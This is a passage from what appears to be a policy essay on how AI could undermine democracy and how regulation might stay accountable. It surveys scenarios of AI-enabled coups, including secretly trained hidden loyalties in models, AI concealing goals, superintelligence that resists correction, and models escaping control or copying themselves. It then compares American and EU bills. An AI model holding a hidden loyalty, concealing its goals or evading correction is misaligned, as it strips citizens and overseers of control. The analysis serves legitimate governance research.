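AI could also change elections. Some researchers are experimenting with "digital twins", models that predict how a particular citizen would vote and might one day vote on that citizen's behalf. A twin that was right 99 percent of the time would probably represent the citizen better than most politicians do. But if the 1 percent of votes that were wrong all moved from one party to its rival, the gap would change by two percentage points, enough to decide many elections. The company that trained the twins could cause such an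 error on purpose.

### States that retreat

Samuel Hammond, one of the three authors, had already described the danger of a weak state in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan*. He expects slow governments to break up or retreat to a few core tasks, while private organisations take over security and regulation. His model is the airport, where travellers accept face scans and bag searches because they chose to fly. He also points to New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years as customers switched to apps such as Uber. The apps' ratings and tracking replaced much of what public licensing used to do.

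In Hammond's scenario for the 2030s, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, AI accountants outwit the tax office, and neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance drones. After 2040, many American cities become company towns with checkpoints, and residents who can't afford private guards seldom leave.

Hammond sees some advantages in private rule, since companies have to compete and customers can leave. But a company does not have to respect constitutional rights, and its customers can't vote it out. Being able to leave is a good protection only if there is somewhere better to go. A libertarian who objects to government checkpoints has similar reasons to object to private ones that nobody can avoid.

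So far, governments have not retreated much. New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018 and set minimum pay for their drivers, and in 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in an evening. Hammond expects institutions to start failing in the 2030s and the worst failures to come after 2040, so these examples don't refute him, but they suggest the American state is at least as likely to become too strong as too weak.

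### Seizing power without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy:

1. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.
2. Armies and governments replace many of these people with AI, partly because their rivals are doing the same.
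3. The AI systems obey one leader, openly or in secret.
4. The leader orders them to seize power, and no soldier is in a position to refuse.
5. Strikes achieve little, because AI can do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler can eventually replace even the allies who helped.

The third step is the least certain, since armies would not knowingly buy robots that were loyal to a plotter. An army might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle what they should do when the two conflict. Or the head of an AI company might secretly have its AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would help build its successor with the same loyalty, and so on, until the armed forces bought one. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

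A plotter could also gain an advantage by having far better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have enough hardware in 2030 for about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI systems could match top experts using as much computation as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion of them. These systems could plan strategy, design weapons or break into military computers for whoever controlled them. The plotter might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

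The US government's attempt to punish Anthropic for limiting military uses of Claude gives this scenario some support. It shows that leaders dislike AI that may refuse their orders, though it is not evidence of a planned coup. On the other hand, most generals, legislators and company directors would lose power in a coup. Davidson and colleagues hope that these people will support safeguards now, before anyone knows who would be able to seize power.

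Davidson and colleagues want governments to require checks for hidden loyalties, buy military AI from several suppliers, and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Without such rules, the public would have to trust companies to restrain their own leaders. But they also warn that moving all frontier development into a single government project would increase the risk of a coup. Their argument supports strict rules that divide control and counts against rules that leave only one developer.

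### A race whose winner nobody can check

Some Americans want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, to protect democracy from Chinese domination. They assume that the first country to build it will have a decisive military advantage over the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that if this is true, the few people who control the system will have the same advantage over everyone in their own country. A race makes the danger worse because the government has to work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight.

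Suppose a defence agency builds the first superintelligence, the system can defeat any army, and the head of the project refuses to hand it over. The president could not take it by force. Congress could pass a law and a court could order the project head to obey, but nobody could enforce either decision. Elections and newspapers would continue only as long as the project head allowed them to.

The fact that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the United States is a weak objection, because he would have needed the help of many other people, and a bomb can't run a government. Officials might take control of the superintelligence before it was finished, but this would only give the power to a different small group.

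A better objection is that several companies or countries might build similar systems at about the same time and keep one another in check, which is likely if progress is gradual. Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage, so their warning applies mainly to sudden progress.

Developers might also train the system to refuse orders that violate people's rights. The public could have some confidence in this if a law required developers to open the training process to inspection. But if the developers made a mistake, a system that refused to let anyone change it would be hard to correct. Some people suggest that a benevolent superintelligence would not need the rule of law at all, because laws exist to restrain rulers whom people can't trust. This would be guardianship by a machine, and citizens would still have no reliable way to check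 that it was benevolent.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race to build superintelligence despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will therefore build the superintelligence.

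The example leaves out the danger to democracy at home. Let *x* be the chance that a superintelligence under American control ends American democracy, and suppose the government considers this as bad as the other outcomes. The total risk of building is then 0.1 + 0.9*x*. If *x* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent, the total risk exceeds 0.2 and the United States should hold back. But the officials making the decision may be the ones who would hold the power, and they may not count the end of democracy as a loss.

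If both countries recognise these dangers, each would rather hold back, provided the other does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back then scores 10*q* on average, and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better if *q* is greater than 1/9, which by coincidence is the same threshold as before. With these scores, inspectors would have to give each country some confidence, though not certainty, that the other was complying. A government that refuses all limits on AI can't give the other country that confidence.

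### Citizens the state no longer needs

Democracy could also decline without a plot or a sudden leap. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. AI could end that dependence in several steps:

1. AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people. The share of American GDP that goes to workers, which has been around 60 percent for over a century, falls steeply.
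2. Governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages.
3. AI also replaces many police officers, soldiers and clerks, so governments need less human cooperation and can stop protests before they grow.
4. Leaders gain less by educating citizens or listening to them, and lose less by taking away their rights.
5. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write and apply the laws, and voters can no longer follow or change much of what the government does.

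Some historical evidence supports the first steps of this argument. States invested in schools and widened political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Bullock and colleagues cite Van Noort's argument that factory employment made mass protest more likely and more expensive to suppress. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the opposite example of the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society, despite their skill as swordsmen, when conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. Carvalho fears that if elites no longer need most people's work, they will reverse reforms such as public education and have no reason to pay everyone a basic income. He presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

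Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or another resource and so can ignore its people. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and proposes taxing AI by the token before governments lose their reason to help citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both provide their citizens with free health care and many public jobs. But Saudi citizens can't vote out their king. Their situation better illustrates what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it shows that a government can be generous to its citizens without being accountable to them.

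A tax on AI could therefore solve only part of the problem. It would pay for pensions and basic incomes, but it would also make the government more dependent on AI revenue and less dependent on the people receiving the money. Citizens would still need a way to remove leaders who cut their payments or their rights.

### The case that democracy will adapt

The strongest reply is *Liberalism Forever*, in which Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government will remain the best institutions even in a distant future full of AI. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx. Marx saw real problems in early industrial capitalism, including low wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis that only a new system could resolve. Instead, liberal countries broke up monopolies and built welfare states, and wages rose far above their level in his time. Goldstein and Salib think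 the pessimists are repeating his mistake by projecting a harmful trend forward without asking how institutions will respond.

They don't defend leaving AI unregulated. Their kind of liberalism includes taxes, redistribution and laws against harmful business practices, and they expect voters to demand more of these if AI takes their jobs.

They base this partly on selectorate theory, which starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $100 million. A president who needs 50 million voters can give each only $2,000, so good roads and hospitals may win more support for the same money. Voters don't need jobs for this to hold. Retired people no longer work and seldom riot, yet democracies pay them large pensions because they vote.

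Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, applied the theory to states that live on income from abroad. An AI economy would be domestic, and the government would need the AI's owners to keep producing and paying taxes. If one company owned all the AI, voters could choose a government that taxed it heavily or took it over. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Venezuela held competitive elections for decades while living on oil, until Hugo Chávez and his successor used the state's power to weaken the courts and the press.

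People may also keep some economic power. If AI systems are used for more valuable work, employers may still pay people well for the remaining work. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could fall if AI and people compete for scarce resources such as energy and land.

The comparison with Marx is useful, but it leaves out how long the recovery took and why it happened. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Democracy might not survive a similar delay with AI. Illiberal governments also responded, as when Otto von Bismarck introduced national health insurance in Germany in 1883 while suppressing the socialist movement, hoping to win workers away from it. Governments made many of these concessions because workers could strike, fight or rebel.

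Goldstein and Salib make the same point using an earlier model by Acemoglu and Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. The elite can offer to share its wealth, but the poor expect it to withdraw the offer when the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because votes are hard to take back. If AI police made revolt hopeless, the elite would no longer have this reason to share power.

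Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might make ordinary people more dangerous to governments, and cite Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. This is an uncomfortable basis for democracy, because a government that feared plagues made by its own citizens would also have a strong reason to watch them all. Goldstein and Salib add that AI systems might have goals of their own and bargain with rulers, but those bargains might not benefit human citizens.

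Carvalho gives another reason to doubt that the industrial past is a good guide. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical work, and people moved to jobs that required more thinking. If AI can do the thinking too, there may be no better jobs to move to.

One difference from Marx's time supports Goldstein and Salib. When Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, most British men and all British women could not vote in parliamentary elections. Today's workers would already have the vote when they faced losing their jobs, and they would be a majority. This makes gradual disempowerment less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as long as the losing side in an election still has to accept the result.

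But that condition fails in a coup, because voters can't tax or break up a company whose leader controls the army's robots. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for advanced AI in a liberal democracy to let one institution dominate everyone else, but Davidson and colleagues describe one. Goldstein and Salib also accept that elections would need new rules if AI systems ever got the vote, because otherwise whoever could afford the most copies could win. Their optimism is therefore best read as an argument for protecting elections and dividing control of AI early, while voters can still insist on it.

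### Why permanent despotism counts as a catastrophe

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the worst governments of the twentieth century did not last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, partly because their successors were less committed and could see that freer countries were richer. Caplan feared that technology could prevent totalitarian governments from falling or softening in these ways. A ruler who lived for centuries would not need a successor, better methods of testing loyalty would keep doubters out of power, and a world government would have no freer neighbours. He guessed a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

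AI could do much of this without extending anyone's life. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders could use AI systems to pursue their goals long after the coup, perhaps indefinitely. AI officials would not grow old, and their makers could train them to always serve the same cause. The leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might also be able to control the rest of the world.

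Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. The disagreement is partly about whether people could recover. Compton's choice makes most sense if a later generation could overthrow the Nazis, while Caplan was imagining a government that nobody could ever overthrow.

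Some people might accept permanent rule by a small group if its values were good. Goldstein and Salib test this idea with an example in which a group that tries to seize power has a 20 percent chance of success, and success would make the future half as good as it could be. Counting failure as worth nothing, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 percent of the best possible future. In the same example, keeping liberal democracy is certain to achieve 45 percent. The seizure would be better only if its chance of success exceeded 90 percent, and few plotters could honestly claim that.

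Strict regulation could also lead to permanent despotism. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of disaster might be used to justify a world government that turned out to be the greater threat. Critics of strict controls on computing make a similar argument about AI, and say that uranium controls are a misleading precedent. Governments can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, but people and businesses use AI chips directly for a huge range of purposes. The critics therefore expect tight control of the chips to intrude on ordinary life and give the people who run it enormous power, at a time when many democracies are already in decline.

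### Comparing the two dangers

The simple calculation below shows what the choice depends on. Its probabilities are invented for illustration and all cover the same long period. It assumes that no future includes both disasters. "AI catastrophe" means extinction or something close to it.

| | Weak regulation | Strict regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 10% | 4% |
| Lasting despotism | 5% | 8% |
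| Either disaster | 15% | 12% |

In this example, strict regulation makes despotism more likely because officials might abuse it. But it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the risk of despotism, so it is still the safer choice if the two are equally bad. Several changes to the example would reverse this result.

| Change to the example | Weak regulation | Strict regulation | Better choice |
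|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | Strict |
| Weak regulation carries no risk of despotism | 10 | 12 | Weak |
| Strict regulation carries a 12% risk of despotism | 15 | 16 | Weak |
| AI catastrophe is 60% less likely under both | 9 | 9.6 | Weak |
| Despotism is three times as bad as catastrophe | 25 | 28 | Weak |

Each score in the second table is the chance of catastrophe plus *w* times the chance of despotism, where *w* is how bad despotism is compared with catastrophe. Lower scores are better. Weak regulation scores 10 + 5*w* and strict regulation scores 4 + 8*w*, so the two are equal when *w* is 2. Someone who agrees with Compton will set *w* below 1 and prefer strict regulation, while someone who agrees with Caplan may set it well above 2 and prefer weak regulation.

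The first change in the table matters most for critics of regulation, who often compare a government that abuses its control of AI with a free society that carries on. In the example, this comparison is enough to make weak regulation look better, but it is reasonable only if the risk of despotism under weak regulation is below 2 percent. Such a low figure is hard to defend given the possibility of coups, races and citizens losing their leverage. Supporters of regulation can make the opposite mistake by assuming that honest officials will always be in charge. They should change their minds too if the risk of despotism under strict regulation is above 11 percent.

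People who doubt that AI will become very dangerous have a different reason to prefer weak regulation. If strict rules cut the risk of catastrophe by 60 percent, whatever its initial level, they are worthwhile only when that initial risk is above 5 percent. Below that, they prevent too little harm to justify the extra danger of despotism.

Real risks are also less separate than they appear in the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and can't easily have other people supervise it. If the AI has goals of its own, it may keep the power for itself. Checking military AI for hidden loyalties could therefore reduce the chance of both despotism and catastrophe.

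The 8 percent figure also depends on the form strict regulation takes. A single secret government project might make it much higher, while published rules, several independent developers and strong courts might lower it. If it fell to 5 percent, the same as under weak regulation, strict regulation would be the better choice however bad one thought despotism was.

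## Regulation that stays under democratic control

The risk that strict regulation will end in despotism depends largely on who can correct the officials in charge of it. Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, offers a way to judge this risk. Its supporters think people are free when nobody has unchecked power over them. They therefore object to some powers that nobody has ever used and accept some very restrictive laws.

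### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive this idea, which treats domination, rather than interference, as the opposite of freedom. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) explains the usual example of a slave whose kindly master could interfere with him at any time but never does. If freedom means being left alone, roughly what Berlin called negative liberty, this slave is free. Pettit says he isn't, because he has to keep the master in a good mood.

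One person can also interfere with another without dominating him. A friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink doesn't dominate him as long as he can end the arrangement. Pettit thinks a law can work similarly if citizens share control of it equally. His *On the People's Terms* (2012) suggests judging whether they do by looking at how people can react to an unwelcome decision. A company that fails a test can put it down to bad luck if the test was published, but otherwise it may suspect that it failed because it offended an official.

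Suppose one country's law delays every frontier model by 60 days while inspectors run a published test. In another country, no law requires a delay, but a minister can ask for one, usually of two weeks, and can extend it without giving a reason. Companies in the second country usually lose less time, but they have to stay on good terms with the minister. Informal licensing in the United States in 2026 also often involved short delays. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's wait to release GPT-5.6 widely lasted only weeks.

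A strict rule can also protect people from private power. If a company can cut off any customer at any time, a law requiring it to give reasons and hear appeals interferes with the company but makes its customers freer.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as non-interference, reply that their theory can explain the slave's lack of freedom. He can't insult his master and then go about his day unpunished, so some combinations of actions are closed to him. Thomas Simpson objects that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense, because a large enough group of citizens could always band together against someone. That is a good reason to treat domination as a matter of degree. The dispute has little practical effect on AI regulation. Nobody knows who will run a regulator in ten years, so both theories favour limiting what that person can do.

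### Seven conditions for an AI rule

In *Republicanism* (1997) Pettit asked for government through general laws, power spread among several bodies, protection against majorities, and ways for citizens to contest decisions. Applied to AI, these ideas suggest seven conditions:

1. A legislature that voters can replace has enacted the rule, so officials can't rewrite it when it suits them.
2. The rule is precise enough for a company to know in advance what it forbids, as Hayek also wanted.
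3. It applies to a few large developers, so that nobody has to watch the public.
4. A court can overturn a decision soon enough to matter.
5. Officials publish their rules, decisions and reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
6. No single official writes the standard, decides whether a model meets it and punishes the developer.
7. The powers expire unless legislators vote to renew them.

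Regulation can be strict and still meet all seven conditions. A complete ban on training runs above a fixed size could do so, while a "voluntary" framework with secret criteria fails most of them.

### Who may block a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, now in force, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law also in force, requires large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state. When SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as part of a move from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047.

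*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The details of the FRONTIER Act below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) of the July version. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and revised it in November.

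| Law or proposal | Who may block a model | On what standard | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A breach of duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk | EU courts |
| SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | None | Not needed |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A fast hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
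| MONITOR Act (bill) | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The conditions for a licence | Ordinary court review, unless Congress changes it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet government safety standards, or an emergency | Ordinary court review, unless Congress changes it |

The MONITOR Act differs most from the others in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may release its model until an official finds a danger. Under a licence requirement, the company must wait for approval, so a slow or unfriendly regulator can block a model without making any finding that a court could review. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that such approval rules may raise due process questions. A firm deadline, after which the regulator must give written reasons for refusing, would solve much of this problem.

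### The conditions applied

The elected European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the EU's AI Act, but only the Commission can formally propose changing it. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission with a two-thirds vote, but that is a poor way to correct a rule about AI. California's legislature and the US Congress can repeal their own laws, though they may need enough votes to override a veto.

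The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe is precise and nearly identical to SB 53's. It is based on the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft left out the words "single incident". Officials could then have added up small, unrelated harms to reach the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Act also requires the harm to come about in one of three ways: the model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

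The FRONTIER Act is vaguer about probability. A risk has to be "foreseeable" and "material", but the summary gives no number, so one Secretary might act on a one-in-a-hundred chance and another on a one-in-a-million chance. The SAFE AI Act leaves far more to officials. Hashim and colleagues write that the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve. This may be the most useful power in any of the bills, because it could stop AI from developing its own successors without supervision. It would also let officials decide which company gets ahead, so Congress should at least require the same published limit for every company.

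SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to only a few large developers because they cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that models above 10^25 pose a systemic risk. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its maximum speed, reaching the American threshold costs about $111 million and reaching the European one about $11 million. Both costs will fall. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller developers. That protects small companies and universities well, but a cheap and dangerous model could remain outside the law until Congress acted.

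**Court review.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an order banning a model at a hearing. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding to renew the ban. Judge Lin took 17 days to suspend the measures against Anthropic. But the bill would require every case to be heard in Washington, where the appeals court upheld the other designation of Anthropic. Companies could no longer sue in California, where Anthropic won.

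The Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) had to ask the administration, in a Senate letter, which officials were deciding on model restrictions and under what law. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would know this without asking. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. Congress should also require the Secretary to publish the orders so that voters can see them.

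Requiring two officials to agree before banning a model makes abuse of that power less likely, but it also makes a dangerous model more likely to get through. If each official has an independent 10 percent chance of abusing the power, the chance of an abusive ban is 1 percent when both must agree and 19 percent when either can act alone. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of overlooking a dangerous model, the chance that it gets through is 19 percent when both must agree and 1 percent when either can act alone. A reasonable compromise would let one official order a short halt and require a second body to approve a longer one.

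The FRONTIER Act divides power less than it appears to. Licensed private verifiers must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, but the Secretary can also act without them and appoints the official who licenses them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 divided power more strictly by making its commissioners harder for a president to control.

The July bill has a valuable safeguard in that it would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still give a different reason, such as foreign access or the security of military suppliers, as they did in 2026. Congress may also create a second route. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

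The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expire, but its summary gives no expiry date for the Act itself. The history of the phone-records programme suggests why a date matters. Officials relied on a part of the Patriot Act that Congress had to renew, and Congress did so several times while the public knew nothing about the programme. After Snowden exposed it, the next deadline forced a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Expiry dates therefore work best when the public knows what legislators are renewing.

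### Private auditors with public licences

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier to assess their models continuously. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a law, and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that did poor work. Private verifiers also keep officials further from companies' secrets and users' data.

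Under the bill, though, verifiers would have to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. By Dahl's argument, that judgment is partly technical and partly a question of values, so Congress or a public agency should set the acceptable level of risk, and verifiers should only check whether it has been met.

The verifier's independence is a bigger worry, because the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for a similar problem among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about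 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced pollution. American legislators could copy this by charging developers a fee and letting the regulator assign the verifiers.

There may also be too few verifiers to compete. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must verify models itself at first because no private market exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach by placing government evaluators inside companies. Government testing is probably better for safety in the next few years, but it makes court review and publication more important, because the same government would test the models and decide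 whether to block them.

### Citizens' assemblies

Dahl's proposal for a randomly chosen group of citizens now has some practical evidence behind it. In 2019, two English citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, considered whether an AI system should be accurate or explainable when it could not be fully both. They preferred accuracy for medical decisions, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors made these sensible distinctions about values without needing to know how to build an AI system.

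In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss chatbots. Participants generally accepted chatbots that seem human as long as users know they are talking to a machine. But Meta had chosen to ask how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones, so the participants did not consider a decision as important as halting a frontier model.

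Whether politicians act on an assembly's advice depends on what they have committed themselves to. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the government then held a referendum in which 66 percent voted in favour. France's climate convention produced 149 proposals, but the government weakened or dropped many, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10. An assembly on AI would fit the Irish model best if a statute required legislators to vote on its recommendations when a regulator's powers came up for renewal. It would be too slow for emergencies, and someone would still have to choose the experts who briefed it.

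### Checks on governments, companies and AI systems

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues for spreading power more widely. It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside the people, the state and businesses, and distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people tell), authoritative and physical. Its model would give each of the four actors ways to check the others, much as a federal constitution divides power between branches and levels of government.

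Treating AI as a separate actor is useful for finding power that ordinary regulation overlooks. A company may obey every safety rule while its system influences what millions of voters believe. But this model could also give people an excuse; a minister could blame an AI system for wrongly denying someone a pension. The model describes how AI functions in society and does not make it a legal person, so a law could use the model to look for concentrated power and still hold a named official or company responsible for each decision.

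In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei also wants checks on both companies and the state. He would let the government block models for only four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism, but doesn't say how it would work. Under the seven conditions, the limit to four risks is a good start, but the protection he leaves unspecified is the harder part.

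His proposals for restraining the state go further than any of the three bills above. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and require those used abroad to respond to courts and legislatures. He would also stop agencies from buying personal data for bulk analysis, which would close the gap that Anthropic complained about in its dispute with the Pentagon. He would give anyone facing government action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. This is close to what Pettit calls "antipower", a means for weaker people to resist stronger ones. This right would be hard to enforce if the government's best model was secret, but a court could refuse to accept an agency's AI analysis unless the other side had access to an equally good system.

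### Triggers agreed in advance

Some rules could wait until the evidence is stronger. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin suggests that people who disagree about AI should agree now on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Suppose a slowdown would cost $1 trillion, and the two sides agree to it only if such an event occurs. A sceptic who puts the chance of that at 5 percent expects the deal to cost $50 billion. Someone who puts it at 60 percent thinks the slowdown will probably happen. Both may therefore accept the deal, committing themselves to the outcome before they know who is right.

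Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because people have already rushed past several events they used to call red lines. A statute could make the response automatic unless legislators voted to stop it. The United States tried this with its budget in 2011, when a law set automatic spending cuts to begin if Congress failed to agree on a better plan. Congress failed, and the cuts began in 2013, though later Congresses repeatedly softened them. Future legislators can still abandon an automatic rule, but they have to vote openly to do so.

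The triggers Buterin suggests would come too late for the worst dangers, since a super-pandemic is itself a catastrophe, and unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Better triggers would be early and specific, such as a model passing a published test of its ability to help an amateur make a pathogen. Someone independent would have to run the test, since even official statistics need protection from the people they might embarrass. In August 2025, after a weak jobs report, President Trump dismissed the head of the agency that publishes American unemployment figures.

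### Slow legislatures

Obernolte himself calls Congress "frustratingly slow", as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By mid-September, none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so not until July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says AI may be able to do almost all the work of developing its successors by summer 2027.

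Some of this delay comes from disagreement. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry, and he can veto a bill. Congress can move fast when it agrees. In March 2020 it passed a $2.2 trillion relief law two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency over Covid. But the Patriot Act, passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, is a warning against waiting for a disaster before writing the rules.

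Legislators don't have to act as fast as AI develops if they have already given someone a limited power to act. That is the main advantage of the FRONTIER Act's temporary orders, and the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would also take effect almost immediately. States may move sooner than Congress. Wiblin describes recommendations from California's governor that would let the state shut down a model in an emergency and limit how much computing power a company may devote to AI-run research. A limit on computing power is easier to state as a number than a limit on how fast models improve. But Californians would be deciding for many people who can't vote there.

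### Captured regulators

Regulators can come to serve the industry they regulate, a problem known as capture. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while increasingly taking the railways' side over time. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because it applies to a few rich companies that employ many of the people who understand the technology. The third condition therefore protects everyone else but makes capture more likely.

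Companies also influence laws before they pass. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A company that wants protection from arbitrary bans has good reasons to ask for limits on officials, but it can ask for so many that they would make the regulator useless.

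State laws could serve as a check on federal regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) considered Obernolte and Trahan's first draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The current proposals all leave stronger state laws in place, so companies would still be bound by them if the federal regulator were captured. The drawback is that a company may have to satisfy several governments, and an official in any one of them might abuse the power to block a model.

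### Governments that ignore the courts

A government that disobeys judges can disobey even a carefully written AI law. In 2016 Poland's government refused to publish a ruling of the country's constitutional court, which kept the ruling from taking formal effect. Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023, but only after it had spent years weakening the courts.

No statute can stop a lawless government from misusing regulatory tools, but legislators can ask what such a government could do with each tool they create. It could use a system for counting chips and inspecting training runs to punish AI companies and favour its friends, and a system for reading what people ask AI to find its opponents. The first kind of system is therefore much safer to build, even if both have the same legal safeguards. The same reasoning favours hardware that can't reveal users' questions, because officials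 would have to replace it before they could read them.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues more broadly that neither democratic nor authoritarian law can hold increasingly autonomous AI to account. But a court can fine the company that runs an AI system, or order the company to switch it off, even if a fine can't deter the system itself. Veitch's warning is more convincing for systems that copy themselves onto computers nobody has identified, which is a reason to act before a model can do that.

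### Unjust laws that pass the test

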